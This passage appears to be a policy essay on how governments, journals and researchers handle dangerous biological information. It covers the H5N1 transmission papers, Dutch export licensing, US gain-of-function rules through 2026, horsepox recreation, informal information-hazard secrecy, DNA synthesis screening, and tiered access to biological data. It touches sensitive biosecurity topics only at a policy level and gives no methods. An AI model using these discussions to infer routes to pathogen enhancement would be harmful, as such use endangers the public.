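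Classification was poorly suited to these papers. The experiments had taken place in ordinary university laboratories, and the results were already known to laboratory staff, the journals' reviewers and some colleagues, most of whom had no security clearances. Fouchier's group worked in the Netherlands, where an American order did not apply. Classifying Kawaoka's paper would have barred nearly every foreign health official from reading it. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017), microbiologists who had both served on the board, call classification impractical for work that begins in an open, international setting. Ordering the journals not to publish would have been a prior restraint, so the government only made requests.

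The government also could not easily hold the details without classifying them, because anyone may request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Act's national security exemption covers only classified information. An agency might have found another exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, but it could not have been sure of winning in court. Five years later, Imperiale and Relman still listed this as an unsolved problem.

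Under export law, scientists who accept limits on publication can lose the exemption for fundamental research. If Kawaoka had agreed to hold back the details, he might have needed a licence to send them to a colleague in Vietnam or Indonesia, where H5N1 was killing people, though he probably wouldn't have needed one to put the whole paper on the internet. Two export lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, thought this made export controls a poor tool for dangerous biology, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). The controls also don't apply when one American tells another something inside the United States.

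Even if the legal problems had been solved, somebody would have had to choose who received the data. *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, asked who would hold it, who would decide on requests and by what criteria, and how a university or public health laboratory could keep it confidential. If enough people had received the data to make it useful for flu surveillance around the world, it probably would not have stayed secret. *Nature* decided in 2012 that, as a general policy, it would not remove key findings from papers or send them only to selected readers.

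The board's majority and minority agreed that the world needed a secure way to share such information with people who had "a legitimate need to know". Imperiale and Relman later sketched one. A group of scientists, security experts and members of the public would decide what to restrict and who could see it, and a body outside government, perhaps a scientific society, would hold the material. They thought that even this group would probably need security clearances to judge the risks. (A more recent proposal would grade access to biological datasets.)

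In 2013 researchers in California reported a botulinum toxin, found in a patient, that no existing antitoxin seemed to stop, and they chose on their own to leave its genetic sequence out of their paper. Other laboratories eventually tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin worked. The researchers' caution was reasonable given what they believed, but it also made their mistake harder for others to find.

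### A Dutch licence to send a manuscript

The Dutch government wanted a say over Fouchier's paper but had no law for the purpose either, so it used export controls. European Union rules require a licence to send certain items with both civilian and military uses outside the Union. These items include dangerous flu viruses and technical data about them. Because *Science* is an American journal, officials treated submitting the manuscript as an export.

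In February 2012, ministers wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that everyone should have access to the results of publicly funded research, but that open communication could also spread knowledge to people who would abuse it. In March they wrote that the research could be published in full for everyone, in full for a limited group, in part, or not at all. They added that even passing on detailed information about the virus required a licence.

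Fouchier said he would never apply for an export licence. "We do not want to create a precedent here", he argued, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He faced up to six years in prison and eventually applied under protest. The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. In its letter, Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), it said that the American board's favourable advice was a factor in the decision.

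Erasmus then sued to establish that scientists do not need a licence to publish. It relied on the exemptions for basic scientific research and for information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal" that therefore went beyond basic research.

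In court Fouchier called the work basic research, but he had weakened that claim by saying elsewhere that it would help to prevent bird flu or lead to vaccines. Any scientist in his position has the same difficulty, because a result's usefulness to public health strengthens the case for publishing it but weakens the claim that it is basic research. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, finds the scope of the exemption contentious in the United States as well as in Europe.

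In July 2015 an appeals court annulled the ruling without deciding any of this, because the judges thought Erasmus had nothing to sue about once it had received its licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) includes an interview with Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. He said that most people assumed the licence rule still applied, and that a scientist who wanted to challenge it would have to refuse to apply and go to court first. Few journals would wait that long for a paper, and few scientists could delay publication that long without harming their careers.

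The rule is also hard to apply. A Dutch scientist formally needs no licence to publish in a Dutch journal, even though foreigners can read the article within minutes. Conference talks and emails raise the same problem. Fouchier had stopped discussing the disputed details before the 2013 ruling, but he had already presented his first results in Malta. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult about security questions. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 and left the work to its own export and biosecurity offices.

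### What each side predicted

People who wanted to withhold the details argued that a flu pandemic could kill millions, so even a small increase in its probability would outweigh the benefits of publication. More than fourteen years later, nobody has publicly traced an attack or an outbreak to either paper. That is mildly reassuring, but if the yearly risk was a fraction of a percent, it would probably not have led to one yet. Imperiale and Relman compare arguing from a clean record to dismissing, in 2000, the danger that terrorists would fly airliners into buildings.

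The other side's main prediction was that scientists who knew which genetic changes helped the virus to spread between mammals could look for those changes in samples from birds and patients. Officials now make such checks. In 2012 the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published an inventory of worrying changes in H5N1, and in 2024 it examined viruses from infected Americans for signs of adaptation to mammals. But the inventory drew on many studies, so it is hard to say how much these two papers added. The minority was also right that surveillance was slow. H5N1 seems to have spread among American dairy cattle for several months before anyone identified it there in March 2024.

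Supporters of publication also hoped the results would help governments choose strains for vaccine stockpiles. Manufacturers mostly base these vaccines on the strains in circulation, and it's hard to identify a vaccine that exists because of either paper. The results may have done more to make governments take H5N1 seriously, but a shortened paper would have conveyed the danger too.

Many scientists thought secrecy was pointless because others would soon rediscover the results. Both groups had used well-known techniques, and the board expected other laboratories to try similar experiments. In May 2013 a Chinese group reported bird flu viruses that spread through the air between guinea pigs. But by then it was public knowledge that this was possible, and the board had never tried to hide that. In Bostrom's terms, the Malta talk had already released the idea, and the dispute was over the data.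 Imperiale and Relman reply that a temporary delay is still better than immediate access for everyone, much as Judge Warren thought in the *Progressive* case.

Perhaps the strongest argument for publication is Campbell's point that other scientists can't test a result or build on it if they can't see the methods. The reply is that a few trusted laboratories could do the checking, but in 2012 nobody had a way to choose them. Campbell also warned that uncertainty about getting credit would put young scientists off the field, as Szilard and Hellman had noticed with graduate students.

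By about 2014 most critics worried less about terrorists than about an altered virus accidentally escaping from a laboratory. Secrecy does little to prevent such accidents, although publishing a method may encourage more laboratories to try it. Refusing to fund the experiments does more, and American policy moved in that direction.

### American policy from 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, the day the board met, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning work that others could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The policy required federal agencies to review projects they funded that combined any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins with any of seven types of experiment. A second policy in 2014 gave similar duties to universities and other institutions that received federal money. In October 2014 the government paused funding for certain experiments with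 influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for work that might create a pathogen able to cause a pandemic.

Critics complained that the lists caught harmless projects and missed dangerous ones. The United States Government (2024) published its next policy in May of that year. It covered more agents, combined the earlier rules into one system, and was to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and in the order, the phrase refers to experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous.

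The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement policy on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bars federal agencies from funding research that could have serious consequences for society and that makes a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to prevent and treat, among other outcomes. Agencies also may not fund work to recreate an extinct agent or create "mirror" organisms, hypothetical life built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. The policy covers all pathogens instead of listing specific ones. If a project only might produce one of these results, a new independent body is to review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

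Under these rules NIH would almost certainly have refused to fund Fouchier and Kawaoka. The rules may also hold back less dramatic research. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. The American Society for Microbiology complained in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

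One passage of the policy gives each agency 120 days to issue guidance, a deadline that passed in mid-November 2026, and another gives 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The suspension continues until the guidance and the review body are in place.

### What the current rules say about publishing

The 2026 policy is much stricter about funding experiments than about communicating results. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the health department's summary, says the policy is not intended to impede the publication of basic or applied research. The policy does not let officials order a journal to reject a paper.

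Its paragraph on publication consists mostly of suggestions, though if a journal asks authors to identify such research, they must describe their precautions, the state of their institution's review and any steps their funder required to reduce the risk from the information. Journals "should consider" a special procedure for these manuscripts, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. Few journals have staff with the training or the access to intelligence to do this well. In 2015 and 2016 *Nature* sought technical assessments of six papers that raised dual-use concerns, and rejected none of them because of the risk.

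The stronger controls are in the terms of a grant. A scientist whose project goes to the independent body must follow an approved plan for reducing risk, which may include warning publishers before submitting a manuscript and other limits on sharing. The 2024 policy was more direct. It required researchers to communicate responsibly and follow whatever the approved plan said about communication, and it provided for cases where the only adequate safeguard was not to communicate the work at all. Such terms are hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, the Reagan directive that rules out restrictions on unclassified fundamental research except those in statutes. A scientist who accepts them may also lose the exemption from export controls.

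Neither policy would settle what to do with a result like Fouchier's once it existed. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden outcome, the 2026 policy requires the scientist to stop immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. But it has no procedure for deciding whether she may publish what she learned, and no channel for sharing it with a limited group.

### Horsepox, and research without federal money

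These rules work mainly through federal funding, so they have little effect on anyone who doesn't need it. In January 2018, David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada published an account of how they had used manufactured DNA to recreate horsepox, a virus that most scientists believed extinct. Tonix, an American drug company, paid for the work and hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine.

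Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but it is a close relative of smallpox, which killed hundreds of millions of people before vaccination eradicated it in the 1970s. Critics objected that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox in the same way. Evans replied that scientists had known for years that this was possible, since others had already built smaller viruses from scratch. The dual-use committee of the journal, *PLOS ONE*, examined the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

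American policy at the time did not cover the project because no federal agency had funded it, it took place in Canada, and horsepox was not one of the 15 listed agents. The 2024 policy probably would not have covered it either, because the only extinct or eradicated pathogens it named were the two forms of smallpox and the 1918 flu.

The 2026 policy covers the recreation of extinct agents, but a company could still pay for the same experiment. An institution that receives federal life-science money must now report such work to its main funder each year, even when someone else funds the work, but the policy only encourages the institution to prevent it. A laboratory with no federal money does not have to report the work, though its conduct may count against it if it later applies for funding. The government acknowledges that it needs new legislation to stop privately funded work, and as of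 July 2026 it had only promised that a working group would explore the options. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* finds the same gap in the rules on checking orders for synthetic DNA, and those checks might otherwise catch a project like this one.

### The biology that governments do classify

Some biological research is secret, but biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so none of it is classified automatically when it is created. Officials instead rely on the president's general executive order on classification. The health department could not classify information on its own authority until December 2001, when George W. Bush allowed its secretary to classify information up to the Secret level. Most agencies that fund life sciences still do not support classified research.

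The United States classified its biological weapons programme, which ran from 1943 until Richard Nixon ended it in 1969. The secret work since then has been defensive and includes intelligence on other countries' programmes, assessments of which attacks would do the most damage and of weaknesses in detectors and vaccines, and some laboratory studies of possible threats. A Department of Homeland Security centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland does some of this work.

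In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several such projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and a Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. Officials said they needed to understand the threat. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the United States has joined, bans the development of these weapons but allows defensive research, and the two can look alike from outside. If a government keeps the work secret, other countries have to guess whether it is defensive, and may respond by starting their own programmes. The dual-use policies in force in 2017 required review of research at universities but did not cover classified research, which outsiders were least able to examine.

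Clearances did not remove the danger posed by insiders either. Weeks after the *Times* report, somebody posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a cleared scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

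## Biosecurity specialists who keep secrets without a classification system

Many people who study the misuse of biology work at universities, think tanks, charities and companies, where nobody has the power to classify anything, but they still keep secrets. A researcher who thinks of a new way to start an epidemic may tell two colleagues and leave it out of the report. A funder may turn down a project because its results would be too dangerous to publish. No law requires this secrecy, and there is no official list of what is secret or set date when the secrecy ends.

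There is little evidence about such private habits. The best public source is *Anonymous answers*, in which 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published replies from 11 specialists on how they handle information hazards. The charity chose people it considered trustworthy and established, interviewed them almost a year before publication, and identified them only by number. All were at least mid-career, and some belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Their replies can show what kinds of trouble arise, and anonymity let them complain about their colleagues, but a hand-picked group of 11 cannot show how common a view is.

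### Each person's own rules

The experts decide what to share in very different ways. Expert 10 asks whether sharing something is necessary to inspire action, whether the listener has the power to act, and whether the listener is discreet. If any answer is no, Expert 10 thinks hard and often consults trusted colleagues. Expert 6 might give national security officials a detailed account, other biosecurity specialists a more general one, and the public nothing about misuse. Expert 11 is wary of revealing even some broad categories of information. Expert 4 admits having no disciplined method.

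So two people with the same finding could do opposite things without either breaking a rule. Some funders have tried to make these decisions more consistent. The National Academies' workshop slides, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), describe a Bio Funders Compact, whose members publicly commit to reviewing biosecurity risks before awarding money. Like the government's reviews of grant proposals, these reviews can catch only dangers that somebody foresees.

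### What the secrecy costs, and what its defenders fear

When Expert 3 started in the field, it was surprisingly hard even to define the problem because nobody would spell it out. The most serious complaint, from Expert 7, is that a few people have gained a great deal of influence by invoking information hazards. When Expert 7 has known enough to check their reasoning, they have made too many mistakes to deserve that much trust. Expert 7 therefore suspects that their threat models (their accounts of who might attack and how) contain severe errors that nobody outside the group can find. The secrets also often turn out to be unimpressive. The secrecy hurts junior staff most, because they can't judge which work matters.

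Private conversations between biosecurity specialists leave no file for a later inquiry to examine, unlike the CIA's restricted papers on Iraq's aluminium tubes, which two inquiries were eventually able to read.

Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, writing for the effective altruism community, describe how somebody can end a discussion by calling its subject an information hazard, and can't give reasons because those might be hazardous too. They say this happens even when the information is already available, and they worry that people will continue the discussion somewhere with no rules.

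On the other side, Expert 11 fears that public discussion of biological threats will inspire attackers, and recalls that in the early 1940s the mere possibility of an atomic bomb was itself a closely guarded secret. Expert 8 is irritated by colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write another explaining exactly how to misuse it. (Expert 8 also points out that some silence has nothing to do with hazards. Governments often avoid accusing others of having biological weapons because they want to work with them later.)

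Some historical evidence supports the fear. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) says that Japan took an interest in germ weapons partly because Western governments had publicly renounced them, which suggested that they might be useful. Al-Qaeda began its own programme after noticing American concern about bioterrorism. According to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025), the group built a basic laboratory using published research but never carried out the large attack it planned.

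The al-Qaeda case also supports Expert 5, who thinks exciting stories about plagues made in garages do more to inspire attackers than the truth does. The work is slow, expensive and likely to fail, and Expert 5 would say so publicly to discourage attackers. But one group's failure more than twenty years ago is weak evidence about what a better-trained group could do now.

The two sides partly have different audiences in mind, since Expert 11 objects to broad public discussion, while Experts 3 and 7 mainly want specialists to tell one another more. They disagree more directly about how many people should be told. Expert 3 wants engineers, social scientists and policy specialists to help, but each extra person makes a leak more likely. After scientists recreated horsepox, Expert 9 had to decide whether to tell more people, and chose to publicise the risk that someone could do the same with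 smallpox, reasoning that governments would not fix a problem they had not heard about.

Expert 2, who works in government, thinks academics need a safe way to report a dangerous finding. A contractor who discovers a weakness can consult a classification guide, but an academic with no government contract, like the university chemist with the faulty sensor, has no guide and often no one to contact. Expert 2 proposes giving academics guidelines and a way to reach people who could fix the weakness.

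This seems sensible, though much depends on who receives the reports. A member of the expert panel that advised Atanda and colleagues warned that information is very hard to control once the government has it, even if officials try to limit it to those who need to know.

### Why nobody can write the list

Officials can list the secret facts about a warhead because few civilians need them. Lewis and colleagues argue that biological information does not divide as neatly into safe and dangerous. Knowing how a common drug works helps doctors, but it could also help somebody defeat the drug. Biologists also tend to build on published work in small steps, so the secret may not be in any single paper.

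The danger also depends on who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know any fact that is easy to discover, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing the same fact could get some of them past an obstacle they would never have overcome alone. A classification guide can't easily account for this difference, and specialists disagree about which situation they are in. Expert 4 says much of the concern would be overblown if few people would try hard to do harm, but has no good numbers on how many would.

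Lewis and colleagues suggest questions rather than a list. How much does the information add to what is already widely available? Is it the hardest missing piece of a dangerous project? Could it become more dangerous as techniques get cheaper? Scientists published the smallpox genome, for example, before anyone could build such a virus from its sequence.

Lewis and colleagues also consider the worst plausible outcome. The botulinum toxin whose sequence Californian researchers withheld in 2013 could at worst have been used as a terrorist weapon, so they lean towards at least limited sharing. The method used to alter the mousepox virus might also make smallpox resist vaccines, which could threaten civilisation, so they would demand stronger reasons to publish it. The comparison is reasonable, but Lewis and colleagues made it knowing that an existing antitoxin worked against the toxin, which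 the Californian researchers did not know when they withheld the sequence.

They also mention that scientists might get a little protection from writing in technical jargon, though they admit it may not last. This suggestion has aged less well, because general-purpose AI models can explain a difficult paper to a beginner. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) says that improvements in these models can also make specialised biological tools easier to use.

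### When the least cautious person decides

Even if everyone applied good questions carefully, deciding separately could still lead to harmful publications. Suppose several scientists have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each estimates the benefits and risks honestly but imperfectly. If even one mistakenly concludes that publishing is worthwhile and publishes, the discovery becomes public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

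In one of their examples, the true value of publishing is −1 on an arbitrary scale. Each scientist's estimate differs from the truth by a random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A scientist publishes if her estimate is above zero, so she must be wrong by more than 1 in the optimistic direction. The chance of that is about 16%. The chance that all *N* scientists stay silent is therefore 0.84 multiplied by itself *N* times, and the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.84^*N*:

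| Scientists deciding separately | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Nobody in the example is selfish, and the errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. Real cases are messier, and two of them involve rabbits. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a few rabbits for hunting, which many others could have done but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. In 1997 a deadly rabbit virus began to spread in New Zealand after the government had refused to allow it for pest control. Crawford and colleagues report that the authorities believed farmers had smuggled it in.

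Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position vote, follow an existing institution's rules or agree on a procedure. American microbiologists agreed on a procedure in 1974, when they stopped some recombinant DNA experiments until a conference the following year could set guidelines. People who can't consult one another should require stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a scientist who knows that three others face the same choice should publish only if her estimate is above 1, rather than above zero. Expert 10's habit of asking trusted colleagues also helps, though less if they all share the same assumptions.

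The example assumes that the errors are independent. Specialists who read the same papers and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them may behave more like five independent ones. Bostrom and colleagues also take seriously the objection that many valuable acts were unilateral. Most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought they should stay secret, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked them anyway. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote that included outsiders might have favoured the leak.

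The unilateralist's curse can also work in reverse. If any one member of a group can block an action, the most cautious member decides, and the group will do too little. A research team that drops a subject whenever somebody calls it an information hazard gives every member a veto. Informal secrecy can therefore let too much reach the public while colleagues share too little with each other.

### What the government withholds from DNA companies

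Expert 5 gives a practical example of too little sharing. Scientists often order custom DNA from specialist companies, many of which check who the customer is and compare the order with sequences they know to be dangerous. When staff are unsure, they can ask the government for help, but Expert 5 says officials share only some of the sequences they believe could cause harm and withhold the rest as information hazards. A company could therefore unknowingly fill an order that the government would have wanted to stop. Expert 5 objects that the government treats the people who screen orders as "untrusted third parties".

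The officials' worry is understandable, because a complete list would show an attacker what to order. The list of topics that Martin Hellman wanted from the NSA would have had a similar problem. The industry's main association has more than 40 members in ten countries, and many of their employees presumably have no clearances. But leaving a sequence off the list helps only against attackers who haven't thought of it, and it weakens the check on those who have. Outsiders can't weigh these risks well, because they don't know how many sequences the government holds back or how easily a skilled biologist could find them.

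The complaint probably still holds in 2026. The government published voluntary screening guidance in 2010. The revised guidance in the Federal Register (2023) introduced a wider category, "sequences of concern", for genetic material that might contribute to disease or other harm. In 2024 the White House required recipients of federal life-science funding to use companies that screen their orders. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an interagency group was supposed to assess the science before the definition was due to change again in October 2026.

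In May 2025, however, the order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research also required agencies to revise or replace these screening rules. As of early September 2026, a new version was still forthcoming, according to the health department's page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which could strengthen screening, was still only a bill in June, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*. There is no public sign that the government now gives screeners its full list. It might do so privately, and neither side would have much reason to announce it.

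Companies and researchers have filled part of the gap themselves. In *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*, Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi describe the SBRC, a consortium founded in 2024 that maintains a shared definition of sequences of concern based on a scientific assessment of the risk. The definition gives screeners a common standard but can't include anything that only intelligence agencies know. The consortium has also drawn up agreements, modelled on cybersecurity practice, for privately sharing weaknesses found in screening software. These agreements come close to the safe channel that Expert 2 wanted, though only for this kind of finding.

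### RAND's two forms

The Meselson Center, a biosecurity group at the American research institute RAND, has tried to replace private judgement with a procedure. Atanda and colleagues designed it for the centre's own work, which is mostly desk research, and hope that other institutions will adapt it. The procedure covers subjects such as AI in biology that fall outside the government's traditional lists of pathogens.

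Before a project begins, its leader fills in a ten-question form, which usually takes less than half an hour. The first question is whether the project is likely to produce an information hazard. If the answer is yes or maybe, the leader describes the possible harm, who might cause it, how to reduce the risk, and what benefits would be lost if the centre dropped the project or restricted its results. Managers then decide whether the project should go ahead.

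The team completes a second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through the project. It has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The team repeats both forms at the end, before publication, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

The team also scores how likely misuse is and how bad it would be, each from 1 to 5. The averages, after some adjustment, place the project on a five-by-five grid, which links it to one of four recommendations:

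| Risk group | What the centre should do |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need to know |
| Critical | Do not conduct the research |

A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, falls in the intermediate group. Managers can depart from the grid and, in difficult cases, convene a review board of RAND staff and outside experts. The board only advises, and the centre makes all decisions.

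Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the grid can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance of disaster in the same box. If the disaster would kill ten million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 at the lower chance and 100,000 at the higher. They recommend extra care and direct calculation for events that are unlikely but very severe.

The first question may be a bigger weakness. A leader who doesn't recognise a danger will answer no and, if managers agree, skip much of the process. Managers may also want the project's funding or the attention its results would bring, and no outside body can overrule them. Still, people have to record their reasons on the forms, and letting colleagues read those reasons would answer part of Expert 7's complaint. Atanda and colleagues encourage institutions to publish anonymised cases or overall statistics. They tested the questions in a tabletop exercise and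 in dry runs on RAND projects, but those tests can't show how well the procedure would catch a real danger.

### Who may see the data behind a *Science* paper

In late 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that AI tools for designing proteins could expose a weakness in the software that DNA companies use to check orders. They told a few companies and officials privately, and a larger team spent ten months testing the problem and developing fixes. Around July 2024, once they had fixes, they told the rest of the industry association. *Science* published the paper by Wittmann and colleagues in October 2025.

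The team found it hard to decide what to publish. The government agencies, biosecurity organisations and other experts it consulted gave contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that people could check the work and build better defences, while others thought such information should never be published. The team left out some sensitive details, but the journal's reviewers asked for them. The team then proposed publishing the paper and storing the most sensitive material separately, for approved readers only.

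The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds this material. The team sorted the items into three tiers by how much each would help a would-be attacker who already had access to public tools. The designed protein sequences are in the least sensitive tier, the screening results are in the middle tier, and the team's software is in the most sensitive tier.

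Applicants give IBBIS their name, affiliation and reason for wanting the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the process starts from what should rule someone out, on the assumption that most people with a good reason should get access. Applicants need an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. If IBBIS rejects someone, it gives reasons and invites a reply. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

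Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay permanently for storing the material and reviewing requests for it, according to the company's *When AI Meets Biology*. The arrangement also provides for releasing the material if the risk falls and transferring it to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard.

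Microsoft and IBBIS had an easier task than the American officials who never produced a plan for sharing the bird flu details in 2012. The two organizations could choose the gatekeeper themselves, companies had already improved their software, and public health agencies did not urgently need the withheld data. The same solution might not have worked for bird flu.

The arrangement is still a form of secrecy, enforced by contract instead of criminal law, although Microsoft describes it as an alternative to relying on secrecy. If an approved reader leaked the software, IBBIS could perhaps sue, but it could not make the software private again. IBBIS also has ties to the study. Alexanian co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, whose researchers led the study, provided the money. A permanent endowment gives a funder less influence than a yearly grant would, but a scientist who wants to challenge the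 findings must still apply to an organisation that helped produce them.

The paper offers some evidence on Expert 7's complaint about threat models that nobody can check. Its final version includes a good deal of information that the first public draft, in December 2024, left out. Even in January 2025, Alexanian said, protein designers who had read other warnings about AI and biology found this one more convincing because it contained data.

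Wittmann said that the major screening systems had a fix within a week or two of the discovery, and that the team then spent a year and a half to two years working out what to publish and how. The team used some of that time to invent a procedure that others can now copy, and IBBIS is already discussing similar arrangements with other groups. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes access tiers for the AI tools, which would also give the people who control access a basis for overseeing how others use them.

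## Biosecurity Data Levels: a proposal to grade access to biological data

Access tiers can also cover the data that AI models learn from. Biologists usually post genetic sequences, protein structures and laboratory measurements online, where anyone can download them anonymously and train a model on them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting a small part of this data. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type would help an AI model predict or design a dangerous virus. The lead author, Doni Bloomfield, is a law professor at Fordham University, and the other eight authors work at institutions including RAND, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and Oxford. A version also appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

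More than 100 researchers had already endorsed data controls in principle at a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. The alternative is to control the models, but academic biologists usually release them openly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

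### The five levels

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost all biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with accredited identities and hardware keys |
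| 3 | Data on how viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | As level 3, with screening beforehand and checks such as facial recognition |

The names imitate the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle live organisms, but the two systems don't correspond.

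The upper levels mostly cover functional data, which link a virus's genes to what the virus does. Such a dataset might record how thousands of small changes to a protein affect its ability to attach to a cell. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the authors, argued in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, that functional data make a useful choke point because producing them takes money, expertise and a laboratory.

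At levels 3 and 4, researchers would send their programs to the data instead of downloading it. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and a model trained on the most hazardous data could not leave the system. British researchers already analyse confidential health records in a similar way, though not to train large AI models. Some of the other safeguards are less mature, and Bloomfield and colleagues admit that keeping data hidden throughout a computation may prove impossible.

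Pannu guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay open and that the top two levels would affect "dozens or less" laboratories, but says nobody has real numbers. The share of data restricted is also a poor measure of the share of work affected. Under Level 1 alone, every scientist who downloads newly produced sequences of animal or plant viruses would have to register.

Ron Fouchier's ferret results would probably fall in level 4 if a laboratory produced them under such a system. Scientists and health ministries with a good reason could then apply to use the details, through the kind of channel that American officials failed to create in 2012.

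### How it differs from classification

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write rules that specify which virus families, kinds of measurement and quantities of data fall under each level. A laboratory's lead scientist would apply the rules before collecting data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision. The board itself would review the most worrying experiments.

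Contractors use classification guides in much the same way, but many of those guides are secret. Every virologist would need to read the board's rules, so the board would be publishing a list of the data it considers most dangerous. This creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

The rules would cover only newly created data, whereas officials can classify an old record if the government still controls it. They would also apply to all scientists, including privately funded scientists, whom classification generally does not cover.

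The proposal has no nationality rule. A foreign scientist could presumably qualify by proving her identity and showing a legitimate purpose, whereas American security clearances normally go only to citizens. But, as with the bird flu papers, limits on sharing could trigger export controls, and Congress would have to settle that conflict.

Scientists could probably still publish their conclusions, since the controls apply to datasets. In some studies, though, the dataset is the main result, and readers can't check the conclusions without it. A new law would satisfy Reagan's directive on fundamental research, but a new condition on NIH grants might not. A privately funded scientist could argue that a ban on posting her own data was a prior restraint. Bloomfield and colleagues cite free expression as a reason to keep the controls narrow, but don't discuss how a court would rule.

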